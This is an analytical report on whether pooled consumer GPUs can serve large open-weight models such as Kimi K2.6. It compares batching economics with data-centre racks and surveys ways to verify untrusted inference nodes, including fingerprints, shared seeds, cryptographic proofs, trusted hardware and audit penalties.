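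Splitting a model over the internet makes sense when no single site can hold it, the task needs that particular model, and slow output is acceptable. The sixteen owners could instead each run a full copy of Qwen3.8 27B and produce far more tokens in total, which is a better use of the cards for captioning photos or sorting documents. Running Kimi K2.6 at a few tokens a second is more useful for a problem that the smaller model never solves, even with repeated attempts.

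## Why does a data centre get more tokens from each chip?

Sixteen RTX 5090s in one office could generate at most about 60 tokens a second for a single user of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips generates 400,000 tokens a second in total, more than six thousand times as many. The rack has about twenty times the memory bandwidth of the sixteen cards, which explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest comes from batching, in which the rack serves hundreds or thousands of users at the same time.

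### Sharing each reading of the weights

Batching increases the number of tokens each chip produces because reading the weights is the slow part of decode. Once a weight has reached the processor, the processor can apply it to a hundred users' tokens almost as easily as to one, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

In a mixture-of-experts model such as K2.6, users in a small batch share less of the weight reading because their tokens need different experts. If experts were chosen at random, ten users would together need about 19% of the experts in each layer, and a hundred users about 88%. The table shows how much the chips would have to read in each case.

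| Users in the batch | Weights read per step | Weights read per token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| 10 | about 100 GB | 10 GB |
| 100 | about 440 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 870 | 500 GB | 0.6 GB |

Sharing saves little with ten users, but with 870 it cuts the data read per token by more than 95%. To get this saving, a pool has to bring many simultaneous requests to the same machines, which is a separate task from recruiting them.

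Batching doesn't reduce how much KV cache the chips read for each user. In a batch of 870, they read 265 MB of cache per user at each step, almost half as much data as that user's share of the weights.

### Epoch AI's model of a rack

Epoch AI assumes that each stage of inference takes as long as its calculations or its memory reads, whichever is longer. The example uses prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000.

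Prefill takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter per token. For one prompt that is 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. The rack can perform these in 0.7 milliseconds (ms) at its rated speed. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 ms per user. The calculations for the answer add another 0.5 ms.

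Reading the weights a thousand times to generate the answer takes 868 ms, however many users are in the batch. Prefill adds about 1 ms for the whole batch, and reading the KV caches adds 0.5 ms per user.

The rack can do both kinds of work at once. While its memory is busy with one batch's answers, its processors can start on the next batch's prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. For a batch of *B* users, a full cycle therefore takes the longer of

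1.5 × *B* ms (calculation) and 869 + 0.5 × *B* ms (memory).

The two are equal when *B* is about 870. Below that, memory is the limit, and each extra user adds very little time. Going from 100 users to 870 raises total output from 109,000 to 667,000 tokens a second, while each user's wait for a complete answer rises only from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds. Beyond 870, arithmetic is the limit, so doubling the batch would double the wait without raising total output.

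These are ideal figures. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which treats attention in more detail and adds speculative decoding, gives 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second. Speculative decoding mainly lets the rack reach its limit with fewer users. Fitting the calculation to real measurements reduced the estimate to 400,000. The fitted calculation includes losses in arithmetic and memory speed, as well as a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. That delay makes larger batches worthwhile. The 400,000 figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest benchmark runs of this AI model used far fewer chips than a full rack.

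Longer prompts reduce output sharply. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 25,000-token prompt needs roughly five times the calculation of an 8,000-token one. The batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit falls from 870 to 130. The same chips produce about 30% as many output tokens as they do with 8,000-token prompts, and only 2.5% as many with 128,000-token prompts. If the rack's output fell by the same proportions, its 400,000 tokens a second would drop to about 120,000 and 10,000 respectively.

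This decline is probably too steep for AI agents, because Epoch AI models every request as a single turn, while an agent keeps resending a conversation that the server has mostly processed already. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now dominate commercial inference traffic, and that servers could reuse stored results for more than 95% of the text in its benchmark. Reuse saves arithmetic, but the stored results take up memory. A K2.6 cache for 128,000 tokens occupies about 4.2 GB, so the rack has room for roughly 3,000 of them beside the weights, while a desktop with 512 GB would have room for two.

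### What the benchmarks measured

SemiAnalysis also counted how many requests the GB200 chips were handling at once in its K2.6 tests, and measured a third, lighter load. The energy figures in the table are calculated from SemiAnalysis's results for tokens per megawatt.

| Requests in progress | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens | Energy per token |
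|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,200 | 64 | 8,980 | $0.06 | 0.2 joules |
| about 167 | 103 | 1,545 | $0.33 | 1.2 joules |
| about 27 | 141 | 733 | $0.70 | 2.6 joules |

With few requests in progress, the same chips cost twelve times as much per token, though each user gets answers about twice as fast.

The token counts appear to include the prompt, because SemiAnalysis prices Kimi K3 per million "total tokens" and the same hourly chip price reproduces its costs for K2.6. Eight of every nine tokens in this test belong to the prompt, so the best result is about 1,000 output tokens a second per chip, or 72,000 for a rack. Epoch AI's estimate is more than five times higher, partly because SemiAnalysis had measured K2.6 only without speculative decoding by July, according to its *AI Inference Overview*. Epoch AI also lets the speed per user fall as low as 35 tokens a second. These two differences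 may not explain the whole gap, so the measured figure is safer to compare with a home machine.

Large batches also need fast links between chips. If four chips share the model, each holds 96 of the 384 experts in every layer and must keep rereading them. With sixteen chips, each holds only 24, and each read serves the tokens of more users. But the chips then have to exchange data about 120 times per step. Inside the rack, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second. SemiAnalysis puts the InfiniBand network that connects separate B200 servers at about a thirty-sixth of that speed, which is still hundreds of times faster than a home connection.

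B200 servers link only eight chips this closely. How much linking more chips helps depends on how fast each user receives tokens. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a GB200 chip in a rack produced 2.4 times as many tokens as a B200 at 64 tokens a second per user. At 103 tokens a second per user, where batches are smaller, the two were almost level.

Expensive chips don't help much without a batch of requests to process together. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the hosting company Umans, reports that sixteen B200s serving one user produced 79.5 tokens a second. Each token of Kimi K3 requires reading about 52 GB of weights, and the sixteen chips can together read 128 terabytes a second, so the theoretical ceiling for one user is near 2,500 tokens a second. The user got about 3% of that, while the chips had enough memory for about 150 long sessions.

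### One user at a desktop

For a single user, the highest possible decode speed is

memory bandwidth ÷ weights read per token.

Apple's M4 Max, a popular chip for running models at home, reads 546 GB a second from memory, but its 128 GB is far too small for K2.6. A desktop with 512 GB of memory that it reads at 800 GB a second, roughly the specification of Apple's largest Mac Studio in 2025, can just hold the weights. It could generate at most 800 ÷ 16 GB per token = 50 tokens a second.

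Batching would help this machine only a little. Ten simultaneous users would need about 100 GB of weights per step, so the maximum total output would rise from 50 to about 80 tokens a second, or eight for each user.

Reading the prompt also takes time. If the desktop can perform 50 trillion operations a second, it needs at least ten seconds to read an 8,000-token prompt and another twenty to write a 1,000-token answer. The next table compares the desktop with the rack. It assumes that the desktop costs $10,000, draws 250 watts and runs continuously for four years, and that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for both. The middle column applies the losses that Epoch AI found in data-centre chips. These may overstate the desktop's losses, because they include time that chips spend exchanging data.

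| | Desktop at rated speed | Desktop with Epoch AI's losses | GB200 rack as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | 33 | 12 | 72,000 |
| Output tokens per second per kilowatt | 132 | 49 | 534 |
| Electricity per million output tokens | $0.32 | $0.86 | $0.08 |
| Full cost per million output tokens | $2.70 | $7.40 | $0.52 |

The rack produces between 4 and 11 times as many tokens per watt as the desktop machines, and between 5 and 14 times as many per dollar. Its lead may be only half as large, because SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives 4,594 tokens a second per GB200 chip, about half the 8,980 above. That figure is for a slower service, at 50 tokens a second per user, which should have allowed a higher total. The desktop figures are even less certain because nobody measured them. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* listed independent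 tests of desktop machines as due only in late 2026.

With just 27 requests in progress, the rack would use about 23 joules per output token and cost $6.35 per million, which is close to the slower desktop. So most of the rack's advantage comes from having many users at once. A pool with good hardware but little traffic would lose that advantage too.

### The case for hardware people already own

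Supporters of home hardware can reply that if someone has already bought a desktop for other reasons, the only added cost of running a model on it is electricity. On the figures above, that is 32 to 86 cents per million output tokens, about the same as the rack's full cost. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost twice as much.

A home machine also competes with the price users pay, which leaves it more room than the host's cost would. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot AI charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6. At its rated speed, the $10,000 desktop would match that price if it were busy about sixteen hours a day. Used for one hour a day, it would cost about $58 per million tokens. Pooling could help by filling the idle hours with other people's requests. Epoch AI also expects demand for tokens to grow faster than supply, which would make large models more expensive and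 push everyday users towards smaller ones.

The argument is much weaker for machines that people have yet to buy. To match the rack's 52 cents per million tokens, a desktop could cost no more than about $860, even if it ran constantly at its rated speed. That is less than two dollars for each of its 512 GB of memory, with the processor and all other parts included, and memory alone sells for far more. Any further rise in memory prices would widen the gap. If the desktop cost $20,000, its tokens would cost $5.10 per million.

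Most hardware that already sits idle in homes can run only small models, so the case for pooling it depends on how much work those models can do.

### How many requests small models can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than twenty models with at most 20 billion active parameters on about a million single-turn questions. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the chat messages, an AI judge compared the small model's answer with that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and counted a win or a tie as a success. The other questions had reference answers.

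For 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the small models succeeded. Reaching that rate in practice would require picking the right model for each question in advance. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3%, compared with 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. Even with the best choice of model for each question, the success rate fell to about 60% in technical fields such as architecture and engineering.

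Supporters draw a historical analogy from the same paper: computing moved from mainframes to personal computers once the smaller machines could meet people's needs on a modest power supply, long before they could match a mainframe. The analogy seems right for ordinary questions, which is good news for anyone who mainly wants independence from large companies. It is less helpful for a pool meant to match a concentrated actor, because the hardest questions are probably worth the most in a contest. The study's main results also leave out long agent tasks, where a small model's mistakes can accumulate over many turns.

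Data centres keep their energy advantage even with small models. With one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as Apple's M4 Max. Processing requests in batches of 64 multiplied the energy efficiency of data-centre chips by a further 11 to 20 times. If the two gains multiply, a busy B200 would be roughly 18 to 46 times as efficient as an M4 Max with one user.

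Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless calculated large savings from using home hardware. They simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, sending easy ones to small models on Macs and the rest to Qwen3-235B on data-centre chips. A system that sent 80% of questions to the right model used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. But they attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, not to the Macs. A data centre could run the same small models in large batches and save even more. They also ran the large model in batches of only sixteen, which favoured the Macs.

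A gaming card can still do this kind of work well. Qwen3.8 27B takes up 14 GB at four bits, and an RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 128 tokens a second for one user. The model uses all its parameters for every token, so even ten users can share nearly all the data the card reads. The card has about 18 GB left for their caches. A pool that sent ten requests at a time to each card could therefore get several times as many tokens from it as its owner does alone, which it couldn't do with a large mixture-of-experts model.

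### Newer chips

The owner of an old machine has already paid for it, but its share of the world's capacity shrinks as others install new ones. Li's analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A pool that added nothing during that year would have kept 38% of its original share of the arithmetic capacity but only 22% of its share of the capacity to run agents.

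The two rates differ because newer chips improved in more than arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore also accounts for memory and the links between chips. H100-equivalents usually leave both out, so they overstate what a pool of older or poorly connected chips can contribute.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (June 2026) compared how many coding agents different systems could serve per megawatt. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, served far more than the earlier Hopper generation. The trade journalist Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, puts the GB300's lead at twenty times. Even in the unusually well-equipped pool that joined Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 run, at least 59% of the GPUs were Hopper chips.

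New chips are also better value for anyone who can afford them. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on GB300s in late 2025 bought 2.3 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s. The figure was 5.9 for Google's TPU v6e and 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2. Across all AI chips, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so a pool that replaces its hardware slowly pays more for each token as well as getting fewer tokens from each chip.

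The next generation of chips has already arrived. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that its Vera Rubin rack, the successor to the GB200 and GB300 racks, led a new benchmark for agents. OpenAI designed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom in about nine months. The newsletter The Signal (2026) reported that Jalapeño did more work per watt than Blackwell, both in OpenAI's tests and in SemiAnalysis' checks, and came close to Rubin on cost per token. A pool could buy the Hopper chips that large companies retire, perhaps cheaply, but it would still have to pay for the extra electricity they use.

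## How can users trust machines run by strangers?

Someone who sends a prompt to a pool gets back text from a machine that probably belongs to a stranger. The machine's owner could run a smaller model than promised, or the right model at lower precision, to save memory and electricity. They could alter the answers, for example by adding a hidden instruction to recommend a product. They could read the prompt, which might contain medical records or a company's source code. They could also register as hundreds of separate participants (a Sybil attack) to collect extra rewards or outvote honest nodes.

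Bad answers and breaches of privacy need different defences. Checking an answer doesn't reveal whether somebody copied the prompt, and a node that never learns who sent a prompt can still return a bad answer.

### How much hosts of the same model differ

Commercial hosts of open-weight models are also tempted to cut corners. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

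A newer audit, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), found much less substitution. In October 2026 Parikh tested 96 services on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One host sold Llama 4 Maverick but almost certainly ran Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with less than a tenth as many parameters. The model's answers resembled Gemma's, it usually gave its name as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but within a week OpenRouter no longer listed the service. Another service probably ran the right model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the other two mismatches remain unexplained. Unofficial resellers can be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the full price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small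 open-weight model.

Hosts that advertise the same model can also run it badly. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75% on a short set of mathematics problems. More expensive hosts were faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy. One host did nearly as well as the others on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, so a quick test with easy questions would have missed the problem.

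Many faults in hosted models are probably errors rather than fraud. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer first tried to run Kimi K2 on vLLM and called the result broken because the model's requests to outside tools failed so often. Moonshot AI's own service made no formatting errors in the same test. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool use of some other hosts was only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version. Moonshot AI has since published its tests and, in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, promises a public ranking of hosts. Hobbyists would probably make such mistakes more often than companies, so a pool has to catch bad settings as well as dishonesty.

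### Why honest machines give different answers

Two machines that run the same model correctly often produce different text for the same request, so users can't reliably check an answer by running the request again and comparing the results. The text can differ because computers round the result of each addition, which means the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

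A GPU splits long sums among many small circuits in a way that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests in the batch. A tiny difference in the resulting sum can change which token scores highest, and every later token then depends on different text. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and produced 80 different answers.

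These differences are mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-for-bit identical results from separate cards of the same type, some rented through Vast.ai. The software, number format, batch size and way the model was divided also had to match. The only exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they become available.

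A pool could therefore require exact matches if nodes recorded their batch sizes and the checker had the same type of chip. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. Alternatively, nodes could run software that gives the same result at any batch size. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports little loss with its own version. For a pool with dozens of types of graphics card, it is usually easier to measure how much honest machines' results differ and reject only larger differences.

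### Repeating the work

BOINC usually sends each job to two unrelated machines and compares the results, which would halve a pool's output. This method suits only tasks with a short final answer, such as a number, and fails if one owner controls both machines. An owner with 10% of the nodes would receive both copies of 1% of the jobs, and one with 30% would receive both copies of 9%.

A checker already has the answer, so it can feed the prompt and answer through the model together, processing all the tokens in parallel as in prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode, so checking a long answer to a short prompt takes between a fifth and a third as much machine time as the original request. The saving is smaller with a long prompt, but auditing 1% of requests should still add no more than about 1% to the pool's work.

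### Fingerprints of intermediate values

The checker still needs something to compare. In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025), researchers mostly at Prime Intellect propose that nodes send a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values with each answer. The method has four steps:

1. Every 32 tokens, the node takes the output of the model's last layer, a list of several thousand numbers, and picks the 128 largest. Rounding affects large values least.
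2. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes.
3. The checker runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest values at the same points.
4. It compares the exponents, which give each number's rough size, and then the remaining digits. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart.

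Machines that ran the agreed model and prompt stayed well inside the limit. At most 18 exponents differed between an A100 and a single gaming card, and at most 28 did in tests of different attention software. Adding a short instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 exponents, and using a different model changed at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues had set the limits after looking at the same measurements, so a few errors are likely in practice. Fingerprinting added 0.26 milliseconds per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

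TOPLOC has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic. A bigger weakness is that a fingerprint shows only that someone ran the text through the right model, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest operator could have a small model write the answer, run the text through the large model once and send a valid fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes this gap. The user and the node agree on a seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The checker then works out which token the model should have picked at each position. More than 98% of an honest node's tokens match exactly. When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far its score is below the expected token's, since rounding usually changes the choice only when two tokens have almost the same score.

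This requires nothing extra from the node. With 300 tokens, batches from a 4-bit version of a 16-bit model scored worse than honest batches in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Smaller changes, such as storing the KV cache at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A pool that advertises the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6 would use that version as its reference.

Token-DiFR was least reliable with a mixture-of-experts model on mixed hardware, the combination a pool running a strong model would have. On that model, it could not detect a slight change in the randomness setting unless the checker's hardware and software matched the node's or the test gave more weight to rare, large deviations. For sensitive cases, the same paper offers a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, which detected a 4-bit model from two tokens and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

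### Statistical tests on the answers

Users can also test a node without its operator's cooperation. Parikh asks a model for one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound" and compares them with the typical answers of 94 known models. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, and the audit of OpenRouter cost $7.20. The method always picks one of those 94 models, so it would label any other model as its closest match.

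Hidden instructions can make an honest node look dishonest. Parikh reports that when a host had added its own instructions, two earlier tests wrongly rejected the genuine model 67% and 53% of the time. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead records which tools a model uses. It caught every substitution among 630 pairs of models, with a false alarm rate of 7%.

All such tests have to resemble ordinary requests, because a node that recognises a well-known set of questions can answer those with the genuine model and all other requests with a cheaper one.

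### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without the user running the model or trusting anyone's hardware. The node first publishes a short code that fixes the weights, and anyone can recompute this code if the weights are public. The node then writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values, so it can't change them later. Random challenges reduce these equations to a small number of checks, which a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

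Proving that a machine ran a model correctly is slow, though proving times have dropped quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one workstation card.

That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At 6.4 cents per proof, proving costs about $16 per million tokens, four times what Moonshot AI charged for output from the much larger Kimi K2.6. The proof is about 141 megabytes, so a node would need almost a minute to upload it at 20 megabits a second, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable also proves a whole-number version of the model, whose top-ranked token matched the original's at only 86% of positions. Whole-number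 versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Solberg's proof isn't zero-knowledge, so it would gradually leak private weights, but this doesn't matter for a public model. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove output from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at about 111 tokens a second on one H100, but by default it checks only one token in each stretch of 1,024. Proofs of this kind could settle a dispute over a valuable answer, but they cost too much for everyday requests.

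### Trusted hardware

Some chips can run a model in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't read. The chip starts with software its manufacturer has signed, then issues a signed report of what it has loaded. The user's computer checks the report and opens an encrypted connection directly into the sealed area. This protects the prompt and the answer, provided the report also covers the model's weights.

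Confidential computing can also run with little loss of throughput on suitable chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100s. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 1% to 3% on B200s with carefully chosen settings, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. The loss is larger for small batches because the chip spends a larger share of its time encrypting data. This puts a pool with little traffic at a disadvantage.

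The user has to trust the chip manufacturers and the hardware's protections against an owner who can open the machine in private. Few volunteers own an H100, so this option mainly suits universities and small hosting companies.

### How often to audit

A pool doesn't need to check every answer if cheating costs more than it saves. Suppose a node saves *s* by cheating on a task, the pool audits a share *a* of tasks at random, and a node that fails an audit pays a penalty *P*. If audits always detect cheating, the node keeps the saving with probability 1 − *a* and pays the penalty with probability *a*. Cheating doesn't pay if

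*a* × *P* > (1 − *a*) × *s*.

If cheating saves a node one cent per task and the pool audits 1% of tasks, the penalty for each task on which it is caught has to exceed 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 cents. (At Moonshot AI's price, one cent buys 2,500 output tokens from Kimi K2.6.) This is because a node that cheats on every task gets away with it 99 times on average before its first audit, saving 99 cents. If audits detect only some of the cheating, the penalty has to be higher.

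| Share of tasks audited | Minimum penalty if audits always detect cheating | Minimum penalty if they detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.09 | $0.19 |
| 1% | $0.99 | $1.99 |
| 0.1% | $9.99 | $19.99 |

These sums are small, but the pool has to be able to collect them. It can withhold earnings or require a deposit, as some crypto networks do. A volunteer has only credit points and a reputation to lose. Delay also makes cheating more profitable. If a node can cheat on another thousand tasks before the pool acts on a failed audit, it saves another $10, and the penalty has to rise to about $11.

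False alarms limit how harsh the penalty can be. If the pool audits 1% of tasks, an honest node that completes 10,000 tasks a day would face 100 audits, and a test with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly fail it about once a day. The pool should therefore combine the results of several audits before it penalizes a node.

The calculation also assumes that cheaters want to save money. Someone who wants to mislead a particular user may be willing to pay 99 cents, and may need to alter only a few answers. With 1% audits, a node that alters ten answers has about a 90% chance of escaping detection. A user with an important question can reduce this risk by putting it to several unrelated nodes, or by asking for something testable, such as a program.

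### Who can read the prompt

An encrypted connection protects a prompt on its way to the node, but an ordinary node has to decrypt the prompt to run the model. The node's owner can then save the prompt and the answer. Repeating the work on a second node shows the prompt to a second stranger, and an auditor who reruns the request sees it too. Even a zero-knowledge proof doesn't keep the prompt private from the node's owner. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves which model ran but assumes the user trusts the host with the prompt.

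A node that holds only some layers of a split model receives lists of numbers instead of text, but this protects the text only weakly. The node's owner can download the earlier layers, try each possible first token and keep the one that produces matching numbers, then repeat this for the next token. This takes a lot of computing but no secret key. TOPLOC relies on the same close connection between text and numbers, which is why a short hidden instruction changed more than half of its fingerprint. Homomorphic encryption would let a node calculate with data it can't read, but is still far too slow for large models.

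*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua et al., 2026) instead hides who sent the prompt. The user's computer encrypts the request and splits it into four pieces, any three of which are enough to recover it. Each piece passes through three other users' computers before reaching the node that runs the model. That node reassembles and reads the prompt but doesn't learn the sender's address. The answer returns the same way. Splitting or reassembling a message takes about 0.3 milliseconds, though the extra stops add network delay.

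This works well for a general question but not for a CV, which identifies its author. For private text, PlanetServe offers nodes with trusted hardware. On H100s receiving 20 requests a second, the sealed mode increased average latency by less than 1%.

Anonymous routing also makes audits harder to evade because test prompts look like any other user's. A committee of known organisations sends these prompts to the nodes, and its members use their own copies of the model to calculate how likely it was to write each answer. They then update each node's reputation, giving the latest round 60% of the weight. Repeated poor scores bring a heavier penalty, and a node with a reputation below 0.4 loses its trusted status.

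When Fang and colleagues replaced a model of 8 billion parameters with models of 1 or 3 billion, the reputation scores of most nodes running the smaller models fell below 0.1 within five rounds of 50 prompts. These substitutions were crude, and Fang and colleagues concede that the method can't distinguish models with statistically similar answers. The audits take little compute. One A100 chip checked about 21 answers a minute, enough to monitor nearly 600 nodes at 50 checks per node per day. The tests ran on sixteen model nodes in a commercial cloud with artificial network delays, and a network of strangers' computers would be less orderly.

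### When one owner poses as many

Sybil attacks, in which one owner registers many identities, weaken most of these defences. An owner whose node is banned loses only what it takes to register a new identity, which is nothing if registration is free. The owner could also run many relays on the anonymous routes and try to work out who sent what.

PlanetServe protects its committee by admitting only organisations with verified identities, such as university research groups. A ten-member committee can tolerate three dishonest members. Ordinary users, who act as the relays, need only an internet address and a cryptographic key to join. In simulations of 10,000 users, anonymity held up well when 5% were malicious, but an attacker who created enough accounts could control a much larger share.

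A pool can make it harder to register many fake identities by requiring a deposit or a period of low-value work before each new node receives ordinary requests. It can also send test prompts to many nodes at once, because one machine posing as a hundred can't answer them all at normal speed. This test catches people who claim hardware they don't have, but not a rich opponent who owns a hundred machines and registers them under different names. Only checking real-world identities would help there, and that would make the pool less open.

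### Compared with a large provider

Users of a large AI company take some of the same risks. The company can read their prompts unless it uses trusted hardware, and it can change the model or add instructions without telling them. Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens after asking Grok 4.7 for the date, but only 12 after asking GPT-4o the same question. Either Grok's developer or OpenRouter had evidently added a long hidden text. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that reduced the quality of answers for weeks before anyone detected it.

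A pool running open-weight models is easier to check than a provider of closed models in one respect. Its customers can use fingerprints and shared seeds, which work only if the checker has the weights. FlashProve may eventually remove this advantage, since it can prove what a model did even when its weights are secret.

When a company runs the model, customers know whom to hold responsible. The company has a legal name and contracts, and its reputation is worth more than it could save by cheating on any one request. Unlike a volunteer with a gaming computer, it also employs people to keep intruders out.

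Pooling also changes the privacy risks. A company that handles all of a user's prompts can assemble a detailed picture of that person. In a pool that assigns requests at random, each machine's owner sees only a few of the user's prompts, but some owners may be malicious. If 1% are, about ten of every 1,000 prompts a user sends will reach them on average. That may be tolerable for homework questions, but not for patients' records, where one leak is enough to do harm.

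### Checks for volunteers, paid strangers and members

The right checks depend on what a node's owner has to lose.

| Kind of pool | Routine checks | Important answers | Private prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Hidden test prompts, with Token-DiFR for long answers | Several unrelated nodes, or tasks with a testable result | Don't send them |
| Paid strangers | Random audits with fingerprints and shared seeds, backed by a deposit | Several unrelated nodes, or a cryptographic proof in a dispute | Only to trusted hardware |
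| Known members | Occasional audits, mainly to find faulty settings | A second member's copy of the model | To members bound by contract, or to trusted hardware |

Volunteers aren't paid, so they gain little by running a smaller model than the one requested, and most of their errors will be accidents. But the pool can't fine them, and a malicious volunteer can return under a new name. Public documents and tasks with testable results suit a volunteer pool best.

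Strangers who are paid to run models need the strictest checks because every shortcut increases their profit. Fingerprints and random audits should control this cheating with a few percent of overhead, as long as each node's deposit exceeds what it can save by cheating before the pool catches it.

A cooperative of universities or companies can rely on its membership rules for much of the trust users need. It knows who owns each machine, so one member can't easily pose as many, and expulsion is a serious penalty. It still needs audits, since commercial hosts with professional staff have misconfigured the same open-weight models. For confidential work, only this kind of pool can combine trusted hardware with an owner the user can hold responsible.

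## Do GPU marketplaces and crypto-paid networks gather dispersed compute?

Paying strangers for the use of their machines requires strict checks, but it can also attract owners who would never volunteer. GPU marketplaces pay owners out of customers' rent. Crypto-paid networks pay them partly or entirely in crypto tokens the networks create themselves. In 2026 payment brought scattered graphics cards together very quickly, but owners used them for whatever paid best, which was often not AI.

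### From listing to payment

On Vast.ai, a typical marketplace, an owner installs the company's software, which tests the machine and lists its chips, memory and connection speed. The owner sets an hourly price. When a customer picks the offer, Vast.ai starts an isolated environment on the machine, and the customer loads a model into it. The company deducts the rent from the customer's prepaid balance, takes a fee and pays the owner the rest. Customers can pay less for an interruptible machine, which they lose if somebody bids more. On Akash, a crypto-based marketplace, customers instead describe a job and owners bid for it.

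*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) recorded Vast.ai's offers on 31 May 2026. The median hourly price was $0.34 for an RTX 3090 (an older gaming card), $1.20 for an RTX 5090 and $4.18 for an H100. The cheapest H100 was $1.47 an hour. At the median price, the eight H100s needed for one copy of Kimi K2.6 would cost about $33 an hour.

The rent covers only machine time, so a group building a pool this way would have to find suitable machines, install the same model on each and distribute the requests itself.

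### Paying suppliers in a new currency

A new network has trouble getting started because customers won't come until it has machines, and owners won't connect machines until it has customers. Crypto-paid networks get around this by issuing new crypto tokens to suppliers on a schedule, whether or not anyone has bought anything. A supplier's daily income is

share of the network's accepted work × crypto tokens issued per day × price of one crypto token.

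The people who buy the crypto tokens from suppliers provide the money, usually in the hope that the price will rise.

Pearl, a network that launched around March 2026, shows how much hardware crypto payments can attract. It issued about 2.1 million tokens a day, worth $1.63 million at the June price of 76 cents. Basu estimates from the network's total computing speed that its machines were equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090s. An RTX 3090 would have earned about $5.08 a day, slightly more than the $4.80 it cost to rent one. For comparison, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, by the strictest count.

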